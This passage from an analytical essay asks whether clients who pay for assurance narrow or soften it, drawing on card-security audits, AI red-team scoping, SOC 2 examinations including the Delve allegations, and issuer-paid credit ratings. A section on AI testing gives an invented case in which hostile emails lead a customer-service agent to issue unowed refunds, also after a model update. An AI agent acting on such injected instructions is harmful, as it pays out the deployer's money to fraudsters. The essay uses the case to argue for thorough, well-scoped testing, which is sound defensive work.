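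In the second case, thieves took 40 million card numbers from Target, an American retailer, in late 2013. Two months earlier, Trustwave, a Chicago firm that carried out many card-security audits, had told Target that the retailer complied with the card standard, according to Fox Business' *Banks Drop Data-Breach Suit Against Target, Trustwave*. On 24 March 2014 two banks, Trustmark National Bank and Green Bank, sued both companies. They wanted at least $5 million for cancelling and reissuing cards, American Banker's *N.Y. Bank Drops Lawsuit Against Target and Trustwave* reported. Digital Transactions called the suit a rare attempt to hold a card-security assessor liable.

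The banks accused Trustwave of a poor audit. They also alleged that Target had hired Trustwave to protect and monitor its systems, and that Trustwave had failed to meet industry standards. Hemenway (2014), in *Banks withdraw suit against Trustwave, Target*, notes that they made this claim "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but does not know first-hand. Trustwave's chief executive, Robert McCullen, denied that Target had outsourced its security to Trustwave, or that Trustwave had monitored the network or processed card data. But eWeek's *Banks Drop Lawsuit Against Target, Trustwave* pointed out that he did not say in his statement whether Trustwave had audited Target.

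Both banks dropped the suit within about a week, "without prejudice", which left them free to sue again. Larose (2014), in *Banks Withdraw Lawsuits Against Target and Trustwave*, attributed the withdrawal to an erroneous allegation against Trustwave, but Fox Business and Digital Transactions reported that the banks gave no reason. Because the suit ended so early, the court never decided whether Trustwave had been careless, and the case did not establish who had set the scope or whether it was too narrow.

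A company can suffer a breach after a clean assessment because the assessor missed a flaw within the scope, or because the company later changed its systems. Such breaches are not evidence that payment narrowed the scope, but they show why a relying party needs to know what the assessor examined.

The FTC looked more directly at the relationship between assessors and their clients. In March 2016 it ordered nine assessment firms, including Mandiant, PricewaterhouseCoopers and Verizon, to disclose how they bid for work and what share of clients they found compliant, according to Data Protection Report's *FTC Orders PCI DSS Compliance Reports* (2016). It also asked whether clients could fix problems before the assessor finished its report. Alston & Bird's *FTC Announces Study of PCI DSS Assessment Companies* adds that each firm had to state how much revenue it earned from these assessments.

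The FTC also demanded sample assessments from 2015, along with the related notes, test results and client correspondence. These records could show whether a scope shrank between the first proposal and the final report. But the orders are not evidence that this happened, because the FTC can issue them without any sign of wrongdoing.

### How the scope of an AI test can shrink

An AI red team's scope can shrink in at least four ways. The team can test the model but not the system around it, use fixed prompts instead of attackers who adapt, switch off the system's tools, or test a version that the company soon replaces. CSET says that testers often test models in isolation partly because they have limited time and capacity, and those limits would apply whoever paid for the work.

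Even when the payer acts honestly, its choice of test and tools can determine what a tester is able to find. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* gives the example of a bank that must choose between testing its building's security and testing whether its employees can be deceived. Lockpicks would help a red team test the building but might make employees suspicious. If the bank gives its red team the wrong tools, it can end up with a false sense of security. Similarly, an AI tester who has only a chat window can't learn much about what happens when the system reads a document.

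Testing with fixed prompts is cheap and lets a company compare one version of its system with the next. But the company can also fix the system's responses to those prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. An adaptive attacker reads each answer and changes approach. Adaptive testing takes more skill and its results are harder to compare, so there's a good case for using both.

Switching off an agent's tools prevents a test from deleting real records or sending real money, but it also removes what often makes the agent dangerous. OWASP tells testers to start by listing every route into an agent, including the documents it retrieves and the output of its tools.

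The choice of version matters because a test result can go out of date even if the deployer changes nothing. The supplier of a rented model may update it, and the agent may then react differently to an attack that failed before. CSET notes that results can also change with the system's guardrails or the make-up of the red team, and suggests repeating exercises regularly. It also proposes testing the model both with and without its guardrails when the purpose is to judge them. Similarly, the card industry's council advises clients to stop their intrusion blockers from interfering with a penetration test, so that the tester can examine the services behind them.

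OWASP's vendor evaluation criteria cover most of these choices. Help Net Security reports that the guide calls for vendors to hold adversarial conversations over several turns, adopt different personas and repeat their attempts. For systems that retrieve documents, vendors should test whether an attacker can manipulate the retrieval. For agents, they should attack the tools, the messages between agents and any memory that persists between sessions. The guide treats vendors as weak if they examine only the model's written output and don't test tool calls or workflow actions.

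Vendors should also provide a safe, isolated environment for tool calls that could do damage. If the vendor has one, there is little safety reason to disable the tools during testing. The guide also recommends regression testing, which means rerunning earlier attacks whenever the system changes, and logs detailed enough to replay an attack step by step.

The guide's advice on measurement can help a reader spot a narrow scope. For agents, it recommends measures such as the rate of unsafe tool calls, and it warns against scores from vendors that don't explain how they calculated severity. A tester can't measure the rate of unsafe tool calls if the tools were switched off during the test, so a reader has reason to ask why a report on a refund agent lacks that figure.

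usd AG's *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026) objects that the guide's division of systems into "simple" and "advanced" is too crude, because an apparently simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions in other systems. The German security firm also finds the guide too favourable to automated tools, and thinks it neglects the websites, apps and databases around an AI system. usd sells broad tests by human experts, so its criticisms suit its business. They are still reasonable, especially the first, because a client could use the "simple" label to justify a cheaper test. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* offers a better starting point by rating each system on its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and the harm it could do.

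These criteria help buyers who want a demanding test, but a buyer who wants a clean letter can ignore them or even use the warning signs to find a weak vendor. A bank that relies on the letter would have to insist on the criteria itself, much as some financial authorities approve the scope of tests on the banks they supervise.

### A refund agent with two scopes

This example and its results are invented. An online retailer has an AI customer-service agent that answers questions in a chat window, reads incoming emails and issues refunds of up to $100. The retailer defines a critical finding as an unauthorised payment or the release of another customer's private data. The same tester could work under either of these scopes.

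| | Chat-only test | Wider test |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Messages in the chat window | Chat messages and incoming emails |
| Refund tool | Disconnected | Connected to a copy of the payment system, with test accounts |
| Versions | The one in use in March | The March version, and the version after a model update in June |
| Critical findings | None | One in March, which the retailer repaired, and one in June |

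In the chat-only test, the tester works hard for two weeks. The agent says a few things it shouldn't but doesn't reveal private data, so the report accurately states that there were no critical findings. However, one of the two kinds of critical finding, an unauthorised payment, is impossible however long the tester works, because the agent has no refund tool.

In the wider test, the tester also sends 200 hostile emails, and the agent responds to six of them by paying a refund that nobody was owed. At that 3% success rate, a fraudster who sent 1,000 such emails could expect about 30 refunds, worth up to $3,000. The retailer fixes the flaw, and the tester sends another 200 emails without getting a refund, though that result can't rule out a success rate of about 1%.

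In June the supplier updates the underlying model. The tester sends the emails again and four of them work. The March retest was accurate for the March version, but a customer who read it in July would be misled about the current product.

The chat-only scope might have been reasonable, for example if the retailer had not yet switched on email or refunds, or had tested them separately. The result becomes misleading when the retailer shows it to a bank or business partner as evidence about the whole agent. Stating the scope in one sentence would fix most of the problem, for example, "We tested the chat window of the March version, with the refund tool disconnected, and did not test email." Readers of a certificate such as AIUC-1 also need to know which of an agent's functions the assessor examined.

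The retailer could also borrow the card industry's approach to boundaries. If it wants to exclude email from the main test, the tester could check that nothing arriving by email can influence the chat agent or reach the refund tool. If that check failed, the main test would have to include email. The retailer would then save money only by excluding parts that really are separate.

### What would isolate the effect of payment

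None of this evidence isolates the effect of payment on scope. The card rules show how much control clients have, but not how they use it. For AI, CSET's 2024 workshop collected participants' opinions rather than counting exclusions, and the OWASP guide warns about shallow tests without measuring how common they are. Developers that test their own models also leave out the surrounding system, even though they aren't paying an outside tester. Narrow scopes alone therefore can't show that clients who pay for tests are limiting them to avoid unfavorable findings.

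A testing firm could use its own records to compare which systems were excluded when the same client bought one test for internal use and another to show customers. If the tests meant for customers were consistently narrower, that would suggest that clients limit the scope when outsiders will see the result. The comparison wouldn't show whether paying for a test affects its scope, because the client paid for both.

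For a better comparison, researchers would recruit companies with similar AI agents and give each the same testing budget. Before anyone discussed scope, an independent engineer would list every input, tool and planned update for each agent. Half the companies, chosen at random, would pay the tester themselves and could hire it again. For the other half, a common fund would pay the tester and decide whether to hire it again. In both groups, the company and the tester would negotiate the scope, and the company would know that a customer would read the report.

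Researchers could then compare how much of the engineer's list each scope covered. Suppose clients left out the most dangerous tool in 40% of the tests they paid for and in 20% of those the fund paid for. About 80 companies in each group would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A second team should then attack the systems that the scopes left out. If those systems contained more serious flaws in the client-paid group, and weren't just more numerous, client payment would be reducing testing where testers were most likely to find flaws.

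## Whether the payer gets a lighter examination: SOC 2 reports

A customer can learn from a scope statement which systems the tester examined, but not how thoroughly. SOC 2 reports are a good place to look for a loss of rigor. The examined company picks and pays an accounting firm, which works under detailed professional rules, and the company's customers rely on the result. In 2026 the accountants' professional body warned that competition on speed and price was threatening these reports, and an anonymous group accused one start-up of faking hundreds of them.

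### How a SOC 2 examination works

The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, established the System and Organization Controls (SOC) family of reports in 2011. A SOC 2 report covers how a company that handles other businesses' data, such as a cloud provider, protects that data. State law allows only a licensed certified public accountant (CPA) to issue one, and the report gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements, according to AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*.

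The company's management first describes its system and lists its controls, the procedures meant to keep the system secure. It also chooses which of five Trust Services Criteria the report will cover: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A report may cover just one criterion or all five, which is partly why Pawlicki objects to badges that call a company "SOC certified". Management then hires an accounting firm and signs a statement that its description is accurate.

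In a Type 1 examination, the accountant judges whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on one date. In a Type 2 examination, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year. Suppose a company promises to close each employee's account within a day of their departure. For a Type 1 report, the accountant might read the procedure and check that the system can carry it out. For a Type 2 report, the accountant would also compare departure dates with account records for a sample of people who left.

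The accountant lists an exception if, for example, one account stayed open for a week when it should have been closed, then decides whether the exceptions are serious enough to qualify the opinion. A clean opinion can therefore accompany several exceptions, and a customer who reads only the opinion will miss them. The rest of the report contains management's statement and description, the tests and their results, and sometimes management's reply. Only parties who know enough about the system to understand the report are supposed to use it, so most SOC 2 reports are not public.

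The accountant chooses the sample, decides whether to accept an explanation for the open account, and judges how much that account matters. A tester of AI agents makes similar choices, usually with fewer rules.

### Independence rules and peer review

The AICPA requires the accountant to be independent of the client in fact and in appearance, but the client can still choose and pay the accountant. The AICPA's code requires accountants to identify threats to their independence, judge how serious these are, and apply and document safeguards. If no safeguard is good enough, the accountant must decline or end the work. The accountant also can't accept a fee that depends on the result.

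The AICPA wrote most of its independence guidance with financial audits in mind, but *Revisions on SSAE Engagements* (2026), from NASBA, the association of state accountancy boards, notes that the guidance applies to any attestation. The AICPA (2025) adopted clarifications for work such as SOC 2, effective for engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2026.

Dozens of software companies now sell tools that help a client gather evidence for a SOC 2 examination, and some also refer the client to an accounting firm. *SOC engagements*, an April 2026 article in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy, applies the code to these arrangements. If a vendor sells a package that includes the examination and sets the examination's price, the accountant's independence may be impaired, because the accountant must set that fee. The article also identifies threats where a vendor imposes deadlines, sits in on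 the accountant's discussions with the client, or charges the accountant for access to evidence. A promise of a "100% pass rate" may break the advertising rules, even if the vendor makes it on the accountant's behalf.

The AICPA also considers an accounting firm's reliance on one vendor for a large share of its clients a threat. A limit on fees from each client would not prevent this. A firm with 200 clients who all pay the same amount earns only 0.5% of its fees from each, far below the usual limits. But if one vendor referred all 200, the firm could lose its whole business by upsetting that vendor.

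Peer review is meant to enforce the standards. An outside accountant reviews a firm's quality system and a selection of its files, usually every three years. The firm generally chooses and pays this reviewer, so peer review has its own conflict of interest. However, the programme's administrators approve the reviewer and check the results. Some evidence suggests that buyers of financial audits care about the results. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The Credibility of Self-Regulation*, found that American audit firms gained clients after clean peer reviews and lost them after poor ones.

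A new firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrolls in the AICPA's peer review programme, according to Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms*. A firm that signed ten SOC 2 reports a week could issue about 780 before that review. SOC 2 is also a small part of what the programme covers. Rubbinaccio (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, collected 24,041 peer review records for Secureframe, a compliance software company, and identified 261 SOC 2 firms.

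The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reported that the AICPA's Peer Review Board told reviewers in May 2026 that one SOC 2 file is often too few to reveal these problems. If a firm's deadlines look unreasonable, the reviewer may need to compare about five files from different partners. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests suggest that the firm did not tailor its work to each client. Reviewers call an engagement that fails the standards in this way "nonconforming", and the firm may have to change its quality system or let an outsider review its completed work. The AICPA also planned, from 1 June, to contact the leaders of SOC 2 peer reviews early in the process. It has not published results showing how many firms failed.

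### How a cheap examination can follow every step

The AICPA's warnings began before the most publicised allegations of fraud. In February 2026 Sean Linton, who chairs its SOC 2 Working Group, said in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* that there were signs that "fast and easy" examinations might sacrifice quality and objectivity. Some vendors promised results in weeks or even hours. Linton said mid-sized accounting firms were under intense pressure on fees, and the article warned that this could push them to tick boxes instead of examining security closely. In April, *Business arrangements with SOC tool providers* (2026), by the AICPA's ethics staff, added that such arrangements can raise significant threats to compliance with the AICPA's code.

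An accountant can do less testing and still produce a report with every section. Suppose 40 employees left a company during the period, and the company closed four of their accounts late. An accountant who checks 25 of the 40 has about a 1.5% chance of missing all four late closures. One who checks five has a 57% chance. One who only asks the personnel manager will miss all four if the manager doesn't know about them. Under the standards, asking management is not normally enough evidence on its own, but Linton warns in a magazine article that rushed examinations may rely on it too heavily.

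In the first two cases, the accountant has tested the client's control and signed a report of the result. If the smaller sample turns up no problems, the cheaper report also looks better. A reader might notice the difference by checking the sample sizes, but not from a summary or badge.

The people who gave these warnings have their own interests. Terry O'Brien, who said that any five reports from some providers would be identical apart from the client's logo, works for Schellman. That assessment firm's chief executive wants stricter qualifications for AI auditors. Traditional firms lose business to cheaper ones, and the AICPA has a reputation to protect. The tool vendors reply that they make SOC 2 more efficient and accessible, and the AICPA accepts that software can improve the work. Pawlicki says most companies hire credible firms. Neither side has published a count of thin examinations.

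### The Delve allegations

Two MIT students dropped out in 2023 to found Delve, which sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar examinations. It reached a valuation of $300 million and joined Y Combinator, a programme that invests in start-ups.

In late December 2025, an anonymous sender emailed hundreds of Delve's clients, saying that a spreadsheet linking to their confidential audit reports had been open to the public and that the reports were fraudulent. Karun Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, told clients that someone had exposed the document by mistake, that it linked to draft reports, and that their final reports were valid.

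In March, DeepDelver (2026) then published *Delve*, a long analysis of the leaked files. DeepDelver is a pseudonym for someone who says they worked for a Delve client and investigated with people at other clients. The files included 494 SOC 2 reports, which DeepDelver searched for sentences that should have differed between companies. One sentence about security software on employees' devices appeared in 493 reports, as did a garbled description of the company's infrastructure. An ungrammatical sentence about security policies appeared in 492.

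The search showed only that 493 of the 494 reports shared particular sentences, though later accounts say the reports were nearly identical. DeepDelver claims more broadly that clients supplied a signature, a short description of the company, a network diagram and a chart of key staff, and that everything else came from one template.

Of the 494 reports, 259 were Type 2. According to DeepDelver, every one of these stated, with the same word missing, that the accountant could not test the control for security incidents because none had been reported. All 259 also stated that the client had made no significant changes to key staff and had lost no customers. Each listed insurance against cyberattacks as a control, but the result beside it was about the absence of incidents, not whether the company had insurance.

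None of the companies may have reported an incident. If each independently had a 1% chance of reporting one, the chance that all 259 reported none would be about 7%. It is much harder to believe that none of them lost a customer. Even if each had only a 5% chance of losing one, the chance that none did would be about two in a million. This suggests that someone copied the results, but it doesn't show whether an accountant later corrected them.

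DeepDelver's most serious allegation is that some draft reports already contained the accountant's tests, results and favourable opinion when they still had no company description, diagram or client signature. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds the allegation that conclusions existed before the observation periods had ended. DeepDelver also accuses Delve of supplying minutes of board meetings that never took place, marking security checks as passed for employees who had not done them, using overseas firms that signed reports without real testing, and presenting those firms as American.

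Delve denies this. It says in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that it gives clients draft reports to edit, and that independent, licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final reports. It says clients can choose their own auditor or use one from its network. It also says that the auditors supplied the report templates, that some overlap is normal because companies follow the same standards, and that the ready-made minutes and policies were only starting points.

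In April, Delve conceded that it had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standards. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik said the company was removing some firms from its auditor network, offering clients free new audits and penetration tests, and halting any automation that interacted with audits. He also said an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences, stolen company data and used it in a smear campaign. Even if that is true, the stolen documents could be genuine. The changes are not an admission of fraud, because a merely careless company might make the same ones.

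Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which co-founder Selin Kocalar described as "parting ways", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026) quotes a leaked message in which Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, reportedly said it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. Delve's departure doesn't establish that the audit allegations are true, because by then it had also been accused of passing off another Y Combinator company's open-source software as its own, which Delve denies. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that several clients announced they were moving to rivals.

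The allegations were still unproven on 21 May 2026, when Chio (2026) reviewed them in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*. No court ruling, regulatory penalty or AICPA finding against Delve appears to have followed by early December. The final signed reports and the accountants' working papers could settle the main dispute. The leaked templates would matter much less if the accountants tested the controls and changed the drafts where necessary. If they signed the drafts unchanged within hours, Delve's defence that independent auditors did the testing would fail.

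### Fabrication is different from leniency

Even if every allegation against Delve is true, the case would not show that ordinary accountants are lenient with clients who pay them. An accountant who decides doubtful points in the client's favour still does an examination, whereas the allegation against Delve is that hardly any examination took place. Fraud of that kind can occur under any method of payment, including when a public body hires the accountant and never checks the work.

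The case is more informative about what clients were buying. DeepDelver's employer negotiated the price down from $15,000 to $6,000, and Delve added a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the full $6,000 had paid for the penetration test, the rate would have been $30 an hour. DeepDelver says that the test never took place and that Delve told them an automated scan was enough. The employer had doubts about the evidence it was submitting, but wanted the report quickly and went ahead. It later sent customers inaccurate answers about its security and, in DeepDelver's words, "kept our mouths shut".

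This account comes from one unhappy client, and other clients may have believed they were buying a proper examination. But it suggests that a weak report can suit both the seller and the buyer until a customer asks questions. If the accountant's firm depends for business on a vendor that promises every client a quick pass, the examination can be weak even without pressure from a particular client.

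### What studies of financial audits have found

Researchers can measure the effect of fees more easily in financial auditing, because listed companies publish their accounts, their auditors' opinions and the fees they pay their auditors. The results are mixed. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found more signs of manipulated profits at American companies that bought more consulting and other non-audit services from their auditors. *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, 2003) found that this result depended on how researchers measured manipulation. After adjusting for company performance, it found no systematic evidence that auditors had compromised their independence.

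Another measure is whether an auditor warns that a struggling company may not survive. Companies dislike these warnings, which can frighten lenders. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no link between the warnings and either audit or non-audit fees. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, found that local offices of the big firms were, if anything, stricter with the clients that brought them the most business, perhaps because a large client's collapse would do more damage to the firm's reputation and lead to bigger lawsuits.

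But all the companies in these studies paid their own auditors, so comparing clients that paid more with clients that paid less can't show what would have happened if someone else had paid. The data also predate the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules for auditors of listed companies. The reassuring results may not apply to a small firm that signs hundreds of SOC 2 reports, because it may have less reputation to lose than the big audit firms.

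The freedom to change auditors seems to matter too. Lennox (2000), in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?*, estimated that British companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite decision about whether to change auditors. This supports the argument that a client can benefit from choosing its examiner even if no examiner changes a judgment to keep a fee.

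An experiment came closer to isolating the effect of who does the hiring. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002), in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, gave professional auditors several ambiguous accounting cases. Some imagined that the company had hired them, and others that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30% more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules. Both groups read the same cases, so differences in the accounts can't explain the result. No real fee was at stake and nobody could sue, so the effect may be larger or smaller in practice.

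These studies give little reason to think that a well-known audit firm will ignore an obvious problem to keep a large client. They give more reason to worry about borderline judgments and about clients that can pick from many examiners, both of which are common in AI red teaming.

### Reports that nobody reads

Paying for a more rigorous SOC 2 examination is worthwhile only if customers notice the rigor. DeepDelver says that quite a few large customers never opened the report and just recorded that it existed. Others asked for the penetration test report or a recent risk assessment, and DeepDelver's employer lost several deals because it could not satisfy them. Chio, whose company sells software for checking suppliers and so has a reason to encourage doubt, also says that customers often stop checking once they have the report.

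Suppose a software company makes $10,000 from each of 20 customers, and a thorough examination costs $20,000 more than a thin one. If only one customer reads carefully enough to reject a thin report, the company saves $20,000 and loses $10,000 by buying the thin examination, so it comes out ahead. If five customers do, it loses $50,000, and the thorough examination is the better purchase. The company pays the accountant in both cases, but its incentive depends on how many customers read the report carefully.

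Changing the payer might not help if nobody reads the report. A customer's security team may have little reason to read it closely, because having it on file shows that the team followed procedure, while finding a problem creates more work and may delay a purchase that another department wants. An accountant paid from a common fund would no longer need to please the examined company, but would still face few complaints about testing a small sample, so the fund would have to check the work itself.

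Even a careful customer can't tell from one well-written report that 200 other companies received the same text. DeepDelver could compare hundreds of reports only because of a leak. A peer reviewer can compare several files, which is one reason the AICPA's new advice may work better than telling each customer to read more carefully. The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board has also proposed stronger requirements on evidence and risk assessment, but had not finalized them by 22 August 2026, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026).

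### What SOC 2 covers in an AI product

A SOC 2 report on an AI product can cover who can read customers' conversations, how engineers approve a new version, whether the company keeps logs, and how it checks its suppliers, including the developer of a rented model. These controls matter because many attacks on AI companies use ordinary security weaknesses. For example, TechInformed reported that LiteLLM, which makes software that connects applications to AI models, traced a breach in early 2026 to a compromised security-scanning component in its release process. The company later announced in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that an independent auditor had completed a new Type 2 examination.

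SOC 2 does not require an accountant to attack the model. For the retailer's refund agent, a report might show that only two managers can raise the $100 limit and that the company reviews every change to the agent's instructions. Both controls could work, and an attacker could still use a hostile email to make the agent pay a refund that nobody is owed. A company could include the agent's refund decisions under the processing integrity criterion, which covers whether a system works completely and accurately, but many SOC 2 reports leave that criterion out.

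Management could also list an annual AI red-team exercise among its controls. The accountant might then confirm that the exercise took place and that the company tracked the fixes, without repeating any attacks or judging the testers' skill. If the company had hired a lenient red team for a chat-only test, the accountant could still meet every requirement of the standard and pass the control, and the customer would receive a clean opinion.

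## Whether the payer gets a better result: credit ratings

An outsider can rarely tell whether a SOC 2 opinion was too generous. Credit ratings are easier to check because agencies publish them on a common scale, and borrowers later either repay their debts or default. Around 1970, the agencies switched from charging the investors who used their ratings to charging the companies they rated, so researchers can compare ratings from before and after the change.

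### From selling manuals to charging issuers

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The borrower, called the issuer, is the company or government that sells the bond, and it usually knows more than the buyer about whether it will repay. A credit rating is an agency's opinion on whether the issuer will repay. The best-known scale runs from AAA for the safest bonds, through AA, A and BBB, down to D for bonds in default. Bonds rated BBB- or better are called "investment grade".

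John Moody published the first bond ratings in 1909, mostly for railroads, and sold them to investors in manuals (White, *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis*). No rule required anyone to follow the ratings, but investors did. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that when Moody rated a bond lower than its market price implied, investors began to demand a higher return on it.

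Regulators later gave ratings legal force. In 1936 they barred American banks from buying bonds below investment grade, and insurance and pension regulators eventually adopted similar rules. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, named Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch as agencies whose ratings counted. It approved only four more in the next 25 years, and mergers brought the total back to three. An issuer that wanted to sell to banks and insurers therefore needed a good rating from one of very few firms.

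White says nobody has established why the agencies began charging issuers. The agencies may have worried that investors would photocopy a friend's manual instead of buying one. The bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 also shocked the bond market and may have made issuers more willing to pay for an agency's approval. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023) shows in a theoretical model that charging investors is efficient if agencies can stop others from using the ratings for free, but that too few ratings get produced if they can't. A customer that paid for a red-team report would face a similar problem if its competitors could read the report without paying.

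By February 2008, S&P was charging companies up to 4.25 basis points (0.0425%) on most bond sales, with a minimum of $67,500, according to *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011). A company could therefore pay up to $212,500 for a rating on a $500 million bond, while investors could see the rating for free.

### What happened when S&P changed its payer

Moody's began charging issuers for ratings in 1970, but S&P waited until July 1974. In between, both agencies rated many of the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this gap to study the effect of payment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

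While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Moody's charged issuers throughout the period, so if bonds had generally become safer, its ratings should have risen too.

S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category, according to Jiang and colleagues' summary of the research. The higher ratings reduced the interest rate by roughly 10 basis points, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. Ratings rose only where S&P could expect higher fees or where the issuer had more to gain because its credit was weaker. If S&P had just adopted Moody's more generous scale, ratings should have risen for the other bonds too.

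This comes closer to isolating the effect of payment than any of the evidence on penetration tests or SOC 2 reports. But a higher rating may also be more accurate. Becker and Milbourn note that agencies consider an issuer's private information only if the issuer pays them, so payment could have given S&P good reasons for optimism. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* examined the same period and found that companies with more optimistic issuer-paid ratings later earned higher profits.

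Both explanations could be true, since S&P could have learned more about its clients and also rated them more leniently. AI testing involves a similar trade-off, because a paying deployer may give its tester much more access than an uninvited researcher has. A comparison of paid and unpaid testers would therefore have to separate the effect of the fee from the effect of the access.

### When a downgrade costs the client money

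Defenders of issuer-pays point out that it worked for about three decades without a major scandal. In slides for Competition Policy International, White argues that the agencies cared about their long-run reputations and had thousands of issuers as clients, so they could risk upsetting one. On this view, the trouble came from the complicated mortgage products of the 2000s, and ratings of ordinary companies were sound.

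*Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) studied ratings of ordinary companies with loans whose interest rate rises when an agency downgrades the borrower. These contracts set the rates in steps, so similar downgrades can have very different costs. For example, Disney's $2.25 billion credit facility in 2005 charged the same rate at A+ and A, but a further downgrade to A- would have raised the rate by one basis point and cost Disney up to $225,000 a year.

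If agencies looked only at credit risk, that cost should not have affected their decisions. Herpfer and Maturana found that when the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade fell by 0.67 percentage points per quarter, or 26% of the average. For 100 typical borrowers, that means seven or eight downgrades a year instead of about ten.

Many of the tests followed the same loan over time, so a company's initial choice of agency or contract can't easily explain the result. The effect was stronger where the agency's own rating decided the interest rate, particularly for clients likely to bring the agency more profit. It also appeared after a collapse in commodity prices, when the affected companies had little chance of hiding the bad news. It stayed roughly the same from 2001 to 2016, despite the agencies' legal settlements with the US government. Herpfer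 and Maturana accept that each test taken separately could have another explanation, but think it improbable that any one alternative explains them all.

Long relationships may have a similar effect. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies that had been with an agency longer had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. This resembles the "familiarity threat" that accountants worry about, although companies may also learn how to present their figures over a long relationship.

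Herpfer and Maturana also looked at who bore the cost of the bias. The banks that made the loans seem to have known about it, because they charged more where a downgrade would be expensive. Funds that later bought the loans demanded much less compensation for the bias, and the banks sold these loans more often and more quickly. Readers of AI security reports may differ in the same way. A large bank with its own security staff can discount a report from a tester the seller chose, but a small retailer may take it at face value.

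### Mortgage products and honest errors

The most notorious ratings were for collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO pools many debts and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first, so the top tranche can be very safe even if the debts in the pool are not.

The safety of the top tranche depends on whether the debts in the pool are likely to default together. Suppose a pool contains two loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and the top tranche loses money only if both default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is 1%. If a fall in house prices would cause both borrowers to default, the chance could be as high as 10%. An analyst who underestimated how likely the loans were to default together would rate the tranche too highly, even without any wish to please the client.

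Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, separated this kind of error from the adjustments analysts made afterwards. They used data from one leading agency on 916 CDOs to compare the share of each CDO that the agency's own model supported at AAA with the share that was rated AAA. A 2009 draft by Griffin and Tang reports that 84% of the analysts' adjustments were upward, and that the adjustments added an average of 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share.

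Analysts' adjustments helped the weakest CDOs most. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, the model supported an AAA rating for an average of 42.6% of the CDO, and analysts raised this to 69.4%. In the top fifth, they left the figure almost unchanged at 85.3%. Insurance, extra collateral and the manager's experience did not explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades, so the analysts probably weren't correcting for strengths the model had missed.

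The agency also applied a looser standard than it had set. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its default-rate standard for AA. After allowing for both problems, Griffin and Tang concluded that the AAA tranches had, on average, only enough protection for a BBB rating.

Flaws in the model can't explain why analysts departed from it so consistently in one direction. But issuers paid for all 916 ratings, so the study can't show what analysts would have done if investors had paid. The study does describe how a client could apply pressure. The banks that designed CDOs had free access to the agency's software and could often predict the model's result before they asked for a rating. If they disagreed with the agency, they could pay a small fee to break the contract and use another agency's rating.

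The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the issuer-pays model by arguing that ratings still put securities in the right order. Over ten years, lower-rated securities defaulted more often than higher-rated ones, even among mortgage securities and CDOs. But the order can be right even if every rating is too high. If a teacher adds ten marks to every exam, the best student still comes first, but some students who should have failed will pass. The right order might be enough for a bank comparing two AI vendors, but not for one that needs to know whether either agent is safe enough to handle its customers' money.

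### More competition for the agencies

Becker and Milbourn tested whether more competition makes credit rating agencies less lenient by studying the growth of Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007, but its share varied widely between industries. The researchers examined how S&P's and Moody's ratings changed where Fitch became a stronger rival.

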